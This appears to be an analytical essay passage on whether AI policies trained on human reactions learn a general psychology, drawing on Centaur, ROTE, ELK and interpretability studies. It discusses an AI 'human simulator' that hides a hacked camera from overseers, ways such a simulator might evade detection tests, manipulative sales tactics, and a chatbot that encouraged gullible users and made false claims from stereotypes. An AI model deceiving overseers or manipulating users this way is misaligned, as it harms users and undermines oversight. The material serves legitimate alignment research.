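The improvement from 0.58 to 0.44 is about 0.2 bits per choice, or about 1.9 million bits over all the choices used in training. By the standard of minimum description length, the data could justify adding at most that many bits to the model. The added weights take about 1.7 billion bits to store in the usual format, so we can infer very little from their number about how much Centaur learned.

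Llama's results without any training on Psych-101 matter more for the compression argument. It came close to the specialised models in familiar experiments and did much better than them when there were three options. Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller version, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on the same choices. It did well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on unfamiliar ones. The two trained models generalised to different degrees from the same ten million choices, but their starting models differed in size as well as in what they had already learned.

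Critics argue that Centaur may predict choices without understanding the tasks. Suppose people in an experiment with two options repeat their last choice 80 per cent of the time. A model that always gives that choice a probability of 80 per cent would score 0.50, close to Centaur's results, without using the instructions. Xie and Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* after testing Centaur on only the history of choices. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, left only the choices or inserted misleading instructions. Centaur still generally did better than the specialised models when crucial information was missing.

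*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) separates two versions of this charge. The stronger is that earlier choices contain everything that can be known about the next one. The weaker is that the model gets its answer from how the text arranges stimuli, choices and feedback, without using what the text means. The paper points out that Xie and Zhu covered only four experiments, as did Liu and Ding, and that neither pair separated content from layout. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, Burr, an outside commentator, noted that Centaur still performed best with the full text. He thought the criticism had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider project.

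A model can also predict well from a person's real history but go wrong when it has to continue from its own predictions. Binz and colleagues checked for this in three kinds of experiment and found human-like behaviour. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a large gap between prediction and simulation in a task where the rewarded option changes. On a card-sorting test that was new to Centaur, a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did, and Centaur kept following outdated rules far more often than people do. This would matter to the company because a policy that plans a whole conversation has to simulate future replies.

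Centaur's simulations can still be useful for tasks close to its training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found that theories developed from its simulated choices can also hold for people. The task avoided a known weakness of Centaur, handling dependencies between successive choices, because participants got no feedback and each choice was independent of the last. According to the paper, such results should become less reliable as tasks move further from the training data.

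Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but dispute what they show. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset but questions whether the model contributes to a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's responses is no evidence that a model works as people do. That is a reason not to call Centaur a human simulator, but Centaur could still have a general model of human psychology.

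Even a perfect version of Centaur would lack much of what the company needs. Psych-101 contains little information about participants' characteristics, such as age or personality, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that most of them come from Western, educated and rich societies. Centaur was also trained to predict people's choices, whereas the company rewards acceptances.

### A mind or a set of scripts

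A short description of human behaviour might contain very little psychology. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who steps onto a pedestrian crossing. An observer who knows what people do at crossings can predict what happens next without knowing where the person is going or what they believe.

Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced a person's observed behaviour, then weights the programs by how well they fit. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. If ε is 0.1 and there are five possible actions, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others has 0.025. When two programs disagree about a step and one of them is right, the odds therefore shift in its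 favour by a factor of 36. If each extra bit of length halves a program's starting probability, that shift is roughly enough to make up for the correct program being five bits longer.

ROTE predicted behaviour up to 50 per cent more accurately than competing methods, including one that infers beliefs and goals. In a game where people moved blocks around a grid, it predicted their actions about as well as other people did. Part of the evaluation suited ROTE, because the behaviour it had to predict came from ten small programs that the researchers had written for the same game. Moving blocks is also a simpler task than deciding whether to trust a stranger.

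Still, scripts are a real alternative to a general psychology. In an invented comparison, the company has 1,000 scripts of 500 bits each, or 500,000 bits in all, and choosing one script takes about 10 bits. If the situation alone decides which script people follow, the company needs 1,000 choices for 1,000 situations, and the total is about 510,000 bits. That is less than half of the 1.1 million bits that the general psychology took for 1,000 kinds of people and 1,000 situations. But if different kinds of people follow different scripts in the same situation, the company may need a choice for each of a million combinations. Those choices take about 10 million bits, far more than the general psychology.

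Scripts therefore work best for behaviour governed by convention, as paying at a till mostly is. A model of a person's psychology is more useful when individuals differ. For example, the retired nurse's reaction to a message from a stranger depends much more on her own history, unless a rule such as "ignore anything that mentions a bank" is enough to describe it.

ROTE also relies on a language model to write the scripts. That model has learned from human text what people usually do, so ROTE can propose a new script for behaviour it has not encountered before. Each script is short and narrow, and the general knowledge is in the language model.

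### Paying only for what is new

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. People write about what they want, why they distrust each other and how they were cheated, so a good predictor of text already predicts people to some extent. If the company starts with such a model, the cost of a psychology is no longer its full length. What counts is

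extra cost = bits needed to describe the policy, given the pretrained model

The policy still has to use those predictions to choose a message. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits instead of a million. In the worked example, one psychology would then be shorter than a patchwork of tricks once there are 11 kinds of people and 11 situations, instead of 227 of each. If the psychology saves 0.021 bits per answer, the savings make up for its length after 48,000 answers instead of 48 million.

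Pretraining also lets tricks be specified in fewer bits. The language model already produces flattery and false deadlines, so an instruction such as "use a deadline" might take 5 bits, where a message took 20 before. This raises the tipping point from 11 to 28. Overall, pretraining greatly lowers the amount of variety needed to make a psychology worthwhile, but variety still matters.

The chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues had already been through pretraining, so it may have needed to learn only that encouraging gullible users earned reward, not how to recognize them. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a model could learn from human reactions alone.

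### Saying what a human would say

In 2021, Christiano worked out how little it might take for an AI system to reuse a model of people. He imagined a system that watches video and is trained on human answers to questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. Engineers hope the system will learn to translate its own model of the world into words. It might instead learn what he calls the instrumental policy, which predicts the answer a human would give or, more generally, does whatever scores well in training.

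Both policies give the same answers as long as the humans are right. If someone is going to blackmail Alice in a way that the humans would overlook, the honest policy would report it, and the instrumental policy would answer as if nothing were wrong.

In Christiano's illustration, the system's model of the world takes a trillion bits and already includes a good model of humans. Answering honestly takes another 10,000 bits, because the system needs rules for expressing its own concepts in human language. The instrumental policy takes only 1,000, because it has to point to the part of the model that predicts the humans' answers. If each extra bit halves a policy's starting probability, the instrumental policy starts out 2^9,000 times as likely as the honest one. Mistakes in the training answers favour the instrumental policy further, since it can learn to reproduce them.

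Christiano also looked for a way to remove this advantage. Correct language use carries a lot of information about the people who use the language. If training fixed the rules for honest answers first, and then searched only among models of humans whose answers agreed with those rules, the rules could shorten the description of humans by about as many bits as it takes to specify the rules. In his example, the total falls back to a trillion bits plus 1,000. He doubted that the details would hold up, but the calculation shows that the number of bits needed to specify a policy can depend on the order in which a system learns things.

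The instrumental policy also doesn't require the system to already have a model of humans for some other purpose. A system could use its own knowledge to predict what the camera will show, then work out what a person watching the footage would conclude. This might be simpler than matching every concept in its own model to a human one, especially if the two models divide up the world differently. Christiano himself found this part of the argument shaky.

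Researchers who study eliciting latent knowledge call a system that answers this way a "human simulator" and its honest counterpart a "direct translator". Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with a diamond watched by a camera. In one case the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. A human simulator says in both cases that the diamond is there, while a direct translator says in the second case that it is gone.

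Some entrants in the Center's contest proposed to detect a human simulator by checking whether another network could easily use its workings to predict human behaviour. The Center replied that a simulator could be so scrambled that no other network could reuse its workings. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator may be simpler than the direct translator. But scrambling makes the simulator longer, so a preference for short solutions wouldn't produce it unless engineers trained the network to pass the test.

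Another proposal was to compress the system's knowledge so far that it could still answer questions but could no longer work out what a human would believe. The Center objected that a human simulator might achieve the best compression, because it can discard everything a human wouldn't notice. It remained unclear whether any system could do this with a realistic amount of computation.

These are all possible cases constructed to find weaknesses in proposals, and they don't show that training usually produces human simulators. They also start from a system that can already predict humans with little compute, so they can't explain how it learned to. The company's policy also differs from a question-answerer because its reward is the customer's reaction. Predicting that reaction is therefore a legitimate part of the task, and no direct translator would earn the same reward.

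### Hiding information about people

If the problem comes from an easily built model of humans, one remedy is to withhold the information an AI would need to build it, in the spirit of Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to avoid human models. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* gives three reasons to doubt that this would work.

Even so, anything people have made contains hints about how they think and which concepts they find natural. A system could use these hints to predict human answers, while an honest policy might have no use for them. Training could therefore still lead to something between an honest policy and a predictor of human answers.

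To learn to answer questions as people would, a system has to learn which distinctions people make, and this may be enough for it to reconstruct how they see the world. The training answers themselves supply this information, so hiding other facts about humans doesn't remove it.

The third reason is security. Christiano distrusts any plan that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He prefers methods that work even if the system has a good model of people and of its own training. If the training process needs to be hard to predict, he would rather add other AI systems to it, since they can grow more complex along with the system being trained.

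Engineers could also try to keep a network ignorant of people by training a second network to extract facts about people from it, and rewarding the first when the second fails. One difficulty, raised in the discussion below Christiano's post, is that if the second network already knows those facts, its success doesn't show that the first network knows them. Engineers can avoid this problem with a random secret by changing the secret each time they run the test, but they can't repeat all of training in worlds where humans are different.

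Christiano conceded that hiding information would defeat his specific arguments for expecting the instrumental policy, and he said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

The company can't hide its customers' reactions from the AI, because they are the reward, but it can make human psychology harder to learn by leaving human-written text out of pretraining. In the worked example, this raises the information required from 1,000 bits to a million, and the number of answers needed from 48,000 to 48 million. A small firm might never collect that many, but a large advertising platform might do so quickly.

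### From random weights and from a pretrained model

The data objection is serious for a policy that starts from random weights and learns only from reactions. With tens of thousands of answers, such a policy would most likely learn a universal trick, a few separate rules or a narrow model like those Dezfouli and colleagues built for each task. A general psychology becomes plausible with many millions of answers, but only if they come from varied situations as well as varied people. A hundred million reactions to newspaper offers would reveal little about how the same people choose a doctor. The model-free robot also suggests that a policy may need far more data than a count of bits implies, since it has to discover useful behaviour by trial and error. None of the experiments with real people described here trained a policy from random weights only on their reactions, so the claim that doing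 so would produce a general psychology remains untested.

A pretrained model gets most of its knowledge of people from text, so the compression argument is no longer needed to explain where that knowledge comes from. Training on people's reactions can still determine whether the policy uses the knowledge, and a modest amount of feedback may be enough. If so, the company would gain little by withholding further data about its customers.

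The company could measure how much pretraining contributes by training two copies of the same network on 50,000 answers, one starting from random weights and the other from pretrained weights, and testing both on groups of customers that were in neither copy's training data. It would have to make sure that the copy without pretraining could process the records, for instance by converting them into short lists of numbers. Otherwise, that copy might fail because it hadn't learned English, even if it could have learned the psychology.

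## What has been found inside trained language models

A policy's messages may not show whether it has a general model of human psychology or a collection of separate tricks, so researchers also examine the activations inside networks. In language models, they have found shared mechanisms that track users' traits and characters' beliefs, though much of what these mechanisms do may have little to do with psychology.

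### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the company's policy has learned to leave the deadline out of its messages to the retired nurse and add a helpline number. If it has a general model of human psychology, some of its components should help predict how people of many kinds react to many offers. One component might estimate the recipient's distrust. Removing it should make the policy worse at writing to everyone whose trust matters, whatever the offer. Raising the estimate for a trusting student should make the policy write all its messages to the student as it would to someone distrustful, without deadlines and with helpline numbers.

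If the policy is a patchwork of separate rules, removing one should affect only the messages that depend on it. For example, removing the rule that gives people over 65 a helpline number would spoil some messages to older customers without affecting those to the student. If the policy uses the same trick on everyone, changing its information about the customer should make no difference.

A human simulator should also contain intermediate steps that follow a person's reasoning. Some activations would represent what the nurse has read, later ones what she concludes about the sender, and even later ones her decision. Changing the activations that represent her conclusion should change her simulated decision but not the representation of what she has read.

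Even a patchwork needs shared parts to read the customer's record, and removing those would harm every message. Engineers therefore have to check that a damaged policy can still report simple facts from the record, such as the customer's town. Damage can also fall between the two extremes, since each arithmetic rule that Nikankin and colleagues found helped with many sums but not all.

### Reading activations and changing them

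Probing means reading a property from activations. Researchers collect activations from inputs for which they know the answer, such as conversations with users over 64, and train a simple classifier on them. A common form is

p = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and p is the estimated probability that the user is over 64. If the probe works on new conversations, the activations contain information about age.

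The network may still not use that information. The policy receives a customer's age as part of the record, so traces of it could remain in the activations even if no message depended on it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a property can be easy to read from activations without affecting the output.

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers need to change the activations and observe what happens to the output, which is called a causal intervention. Steering replaces x with x + Nv, where v is a direction such as "older" and N sets the strength of the change. Patching copies activations from one input to another. If engineers copied part of the nurse's activations into the student's and the student's message no longer included a deadline, that would show that the part influences the choice of message.

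Interventions can mislead too, because a strong one may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. One check is to remove the component while the network processes an ordinary input. If the behaviour disappears, but removing a random component of the same size has little effect, the network probably relies on the original component in normal use.

### A chatbot's estimates of its user

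In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They read and changed its internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used language models to write 13,900 training conversations in which the simulated users had known traits. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence about the user's age or another trait, and trained probes on the chatbot's activations at the last word of that sentence. The best probes identified the traits correctly in 94 to 98 per cent of new conversations.

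The researchers then asked the chatbot 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered its activations towards opposite values of the trait and asked GPT-4 to judge which answer belonged to which value. GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the trait. The probes that read a trait most accurately were not the best for steering. For gender, one set of probes read the trait correctly 94 per cent of the time and steered successfully on 80 per cent of questions, while another set read it correctly 91 per cent of the time and steered successfully on 93 per cent.

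The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. They also built a dashboard that displayed the chatbot's estimates and let 19 people change them. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and received an eight-day one after he lowered the estimate of his status. While the dashboard wrongly showed him as female, the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, consistent with that estimate.

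After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

The same estimate affected answers about both flights and holidays, as we would expect of a shared component. But a collection of stereotypes could also draw on one estimate, with one rule for flights and another for the length of a trip. The false claim about flights looks more like a stereotype than a prediction of what a poorer traveller would want. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the chatbot predicted users' reactions, which a general model of human psychology would have to do.

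### How models look up a character's belief

Beliefs are closer to psychology than age or income. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave models short stories such as this one: Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the researchers traced the answer through these steps:

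1. In layers 20 to 34, the model tags the characters and objects by their order in the story. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at the word "coffee" contain copies of Carla's tag and the cup's tag, along with a tag for the second drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their tags also reach the last position in the text. The model uses them to find the matching tags at "coffee" and retrieves the tag for the second drink.
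4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this tag to retrieve the word "coffee" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. To test the last one, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and copied the activations at the last position from this story into the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activations already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied activations contained only the tag for the first drink, which was beer in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 cases.

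If the story says that Carla can observe Bob, the model creates another tag for that sentence. In layers 24 to 31, it uses this tag to retrieve information about Bob, so it can answer that Carla knows about the beer. Prakash and colleagues were less sure exactly what information this step retrieves.

The procedure works for different names and drinks because the tags record only the order in which they appear. It is far shorter than a separate rule for every combination, which is evidence against a patchwork of such rules on this task. But similar tags also help models track objects in tasks that don't involve beliefs. The procedure also doesn't resemble a simulation of Carla, because the model looks up her belief when the question arrives instead of working through her reasoning.

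### One store for beliefs and facts

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined how models keep a belief apart from the truth in texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found two separate mechanisms in three families of models. The slot holds a colour, and the router, which acts at the end of the question, determines whether the model reads out the colour Anna believes the cup is or the real one.

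The slot works the same way for beliefs and facts. The activations that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of their full effect. To test the router, the researchers copied in part of the activations from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. When asked a question it would normally answer with the real colour of Anna's cup, the model instead gave the colour she believed it to be, and never the colour from the other sentence.

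Removing the router while OLMo-2-7B processed ordinary text reduced its correct answers about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, whereas removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference. The model therefore relies on the router in normal use, at least for these simple sentences.

The experiment also shows how a probe can mislead. In one model, a probe classified colour words perfectly by whether they came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the slot that controlled the answer didn't distinguish between the two. A researcher who relied on the probe might have concluded that the model stores beliefs separately.

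The models used the same slot for beliefs stated in the text and beliefs they had to infer from what a character had seen. In models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), activations that controlled one type of answer controlled the other with 74 to 97 per cent of their full effect. This resembles Whiten's intervening variable, because different kinds of evidence feed one internal state. But Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that models also use this arrangement for fiction, hypothetical cases and other times. One mechanism for all of these is more economical than a separate one for beliefs, but less specific to psychology. This bears on the sixth premise of the compression argument, that the short solution is a psychology.

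Other evidence suggests that models develop components for reasoning about beliefs during pretraining. *Mechanist* (2026) describes "belief heads" in the Pythia models. A head is a component that moves information between words. In Pythia-1B, the effect of switching these heads off changed along with the model's ability to reason about beliefs between steps 2,000 and 143,000 of training. This supports the idea that predicting text can produce such components without any reward for influencing people.

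### Small changes that break the answer

Psychologists often test for theory of mind with a false-belief task, in which a character lacks information that the test-taker has. In one version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without seeing inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that she no longer had a good reason to expect it. The table shows the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" as her belief.

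| Story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

With the transparent bag, the model also completed a sentence about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating. It gave popcorn a probability of 58 per cent, although it had just given a 95 per cent probability to her believing that the bag held chocolate. An extra space in the text seems to have been enough to change the answer about what she loves eating to chocolate. If one estimate of Sam's belief controlled both answers, they should have agreed.

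Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. Natalie Shapira and colleagues also found that models' accuracy dropped after slight changes to false-belief tasks. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) cites both papers as evidence that models may rely on superficial patterns in the tests.

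Another explanation is that the models handled beliefs well enough but misinterpreted the scene. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find where models went wrong, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is inside. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating such implications explicitly corrects many of the errors.

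This may explain why a model can have the lookback mechanism and still fail Ullman's tests. The stories used by Prakash and colleagues stated whether one character could observe another, whereas Ullman's required the model to work out what Sam could see. A general procedure for tracking beliefs still gives wrong answers if it starts from the wrong facts. The company's policy could also fail this way if it had a good model of distrust but didn't recognise the brother's phone call as a reason for distrust.

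In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new tests based on Ullman's changes, in case models had seen the originals in training. Newer models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5, coped better with altered tasks and wording. The researchers thought that reasoning helped the models find correct answers more reliably, and saw no evidence of a fundamentally new kind of theory of mind.

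### Beliefs about beliefs

Harder tests require a model to work out what one person thinks another person thinks. Suppose Amy and Ben see someone put a cake in the fridge, and Amy moves it to a shelf while Ben is out. Amy believes the cake is on the shelf, but she thinks Ben believes it is still in the fridge, because he didn't see her move it. If Ben does see her move it, Amy thinks they both believe it is on the shelf, and a model can answer correctly by reporting where the cake is.

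*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a question's "effective order", the number of separate events needed to settle all its layers. The question about Amy and Ben has an effective order of two in the first version of the story and one in the second. In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, only 2.5 per cent of the questions with four layers of belief had an effective order of four. High scores on those questions are therefore weak evidence that a model can keep four perspectives apart.

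The researchers wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depended on a different event. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, correctly answered an average of 73.5 per cent of the one-layer questions and 20 per cent of the four-layer questions. With reasoning switched on, the four-layer average rose to 60.5 per cent. In a small pilot, people correctly answered about 9 per cent of the questions with four or five layers, though they couldn't reread the stories. Failing such questions therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks an ordinary human understanding of beliefs.

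You et al. intervened on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B to find out why the models failed. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made that answer much less likely. Many wrong answers would have been right for a question with fewer layers, and in most of these cases, the paragraph that mattered most was the one that settled the simpler question. The models seem to have looked up a belief but stopped too early in the chain.

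Given a record of who saw what, a short program can solve these questions exactly. In one test, the researchers' program answered all 90 questions correctly with correct records. When language models wrote the records, it answered 73.1 per cent correctly. The program's method, like the schoolbook method of addition, is short and general, but the models don't apply it reliably on their own.

### What accuracy leaves out

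An accurate model of people can still be harmful to use. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, studied systems that act on guesses about their teammates. If a correct guess gains one point and a wrong one loses c points, acting on guesses pays only when the share of correct guesses is above

c / (1 + c)

If a wrong guess about a customer costs the company twice what a correct one gains, the policy must be right more than two thirds of the time to profit. If a wrong guess costs nine times the gain, perhaps because offended customers leave for good, the policy must be right more than 90 per cent of the time. A policy accurate enough for one offer can therefore be harmful for another.

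Several copies of a model may also misjudge the same person. In Beaumaster and Schrater's experiments, the error rate fell from 32 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini to 11 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. But the chance that three copies watching the same teammate were all wrong fell only from 16 to 9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4 to 0.15 per cent. If the company used three copies of its policy to check one another, they might all misread the nurse. These results concern whether a system is safe to rely on and don't show whether it contains a theory of mind.

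Researchers also disagree about what theory of mind is. *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop proceedings (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), describes a wide gap between scientific and engineering views. In one talk, the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests and argued that the core of theory of mind is generalising a person's traits from one context to another. A general psychology would have to do something close to that for the company, and a question about where Sam expects to find chocolate doesn't test that ability.

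*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* points out that most tests also require the model only to predict what a character will do, not to influence anyone. The company's policy has to predict what people will do and influence them.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Most of this evidence comes from models already trained on large amounts of human text. LLaMa2Chat was also trained on people's preferences between replies, but Chen and colleagues examined only the finished chatbot, so their results can't show which stage of training produced its estimates of users.

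Steele and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after comparison by testing models with and without instruction tuning. In the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the activations that controlled stated beliefs had only 47 per cent of their full effect on inferred beliefs, less than in any of the untuned models they tested. The effect of inferred-belief activations on stated beliefs remained strong, at 89 per cent. A tuned OLMo-2 model showed no such imbalance. Later training may reorganise mechanisms that a model already has, but instruction tuning differs from training on the reactions of many different people.

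The company could test the compression argument more directly by saving copies of its policy before, during and after training on customers' reactions. In each copy, engineers would look for a direction in the activations that represents distrust, using only newspaper offers. They would then steer the policy along that direction while it handled electricity offers and calculate

transfer = effect of the newspaper direction ÷ effect of a direction found using electricity offers

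Suppose the electricity direction lowers the predicted acceptance of messages with a deadline by 40 percentage points. If the newspaper direction lowers it by 36 points, transfer is 0.9, which suggests a shared estimate of distrust. If the newspaper direction lowers it by only 4 points, transfer is 0.1, and the policy probably handles the two offers separately. Engineers can run the same test on the copy from before training by prompting it to predict whether a customer will accept.

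High transfer from the start would mean that the policy's estimate of distrust came from pretraining. The compression argument would have much stronger support if transfer started low, rose during training, and rose further when the same number of messages covered more kinds of customers. If acceptances increased while transfer stayed low, the policy would more likely have learned a collection of separate tricks.

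The engineers would also need to train a comparison copy on the same messages, but with the customers' answers shuffled so they no longer depend on the customer or the message. Any rise in transfer in that copy would come from something other than learning how people react. Repeating the experiment from random weights would show whether reactions alone can produce a shared estimate. The engineers could look for a simulator by checking whether changing what the nurse has read also changes the policy's later estimates of her conclusion and decision.

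It would be easier to start with the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. That chatbot gave harmful encouragement to users who liked red. Engineers could check whether a red armband now activates a representation of gullible people that the model had before this training, or whether the model learned a direct link from red to encouragement. If the armband activates the older representation, steering that representation should also change how the chatbot treats users who show no sign of liking red.
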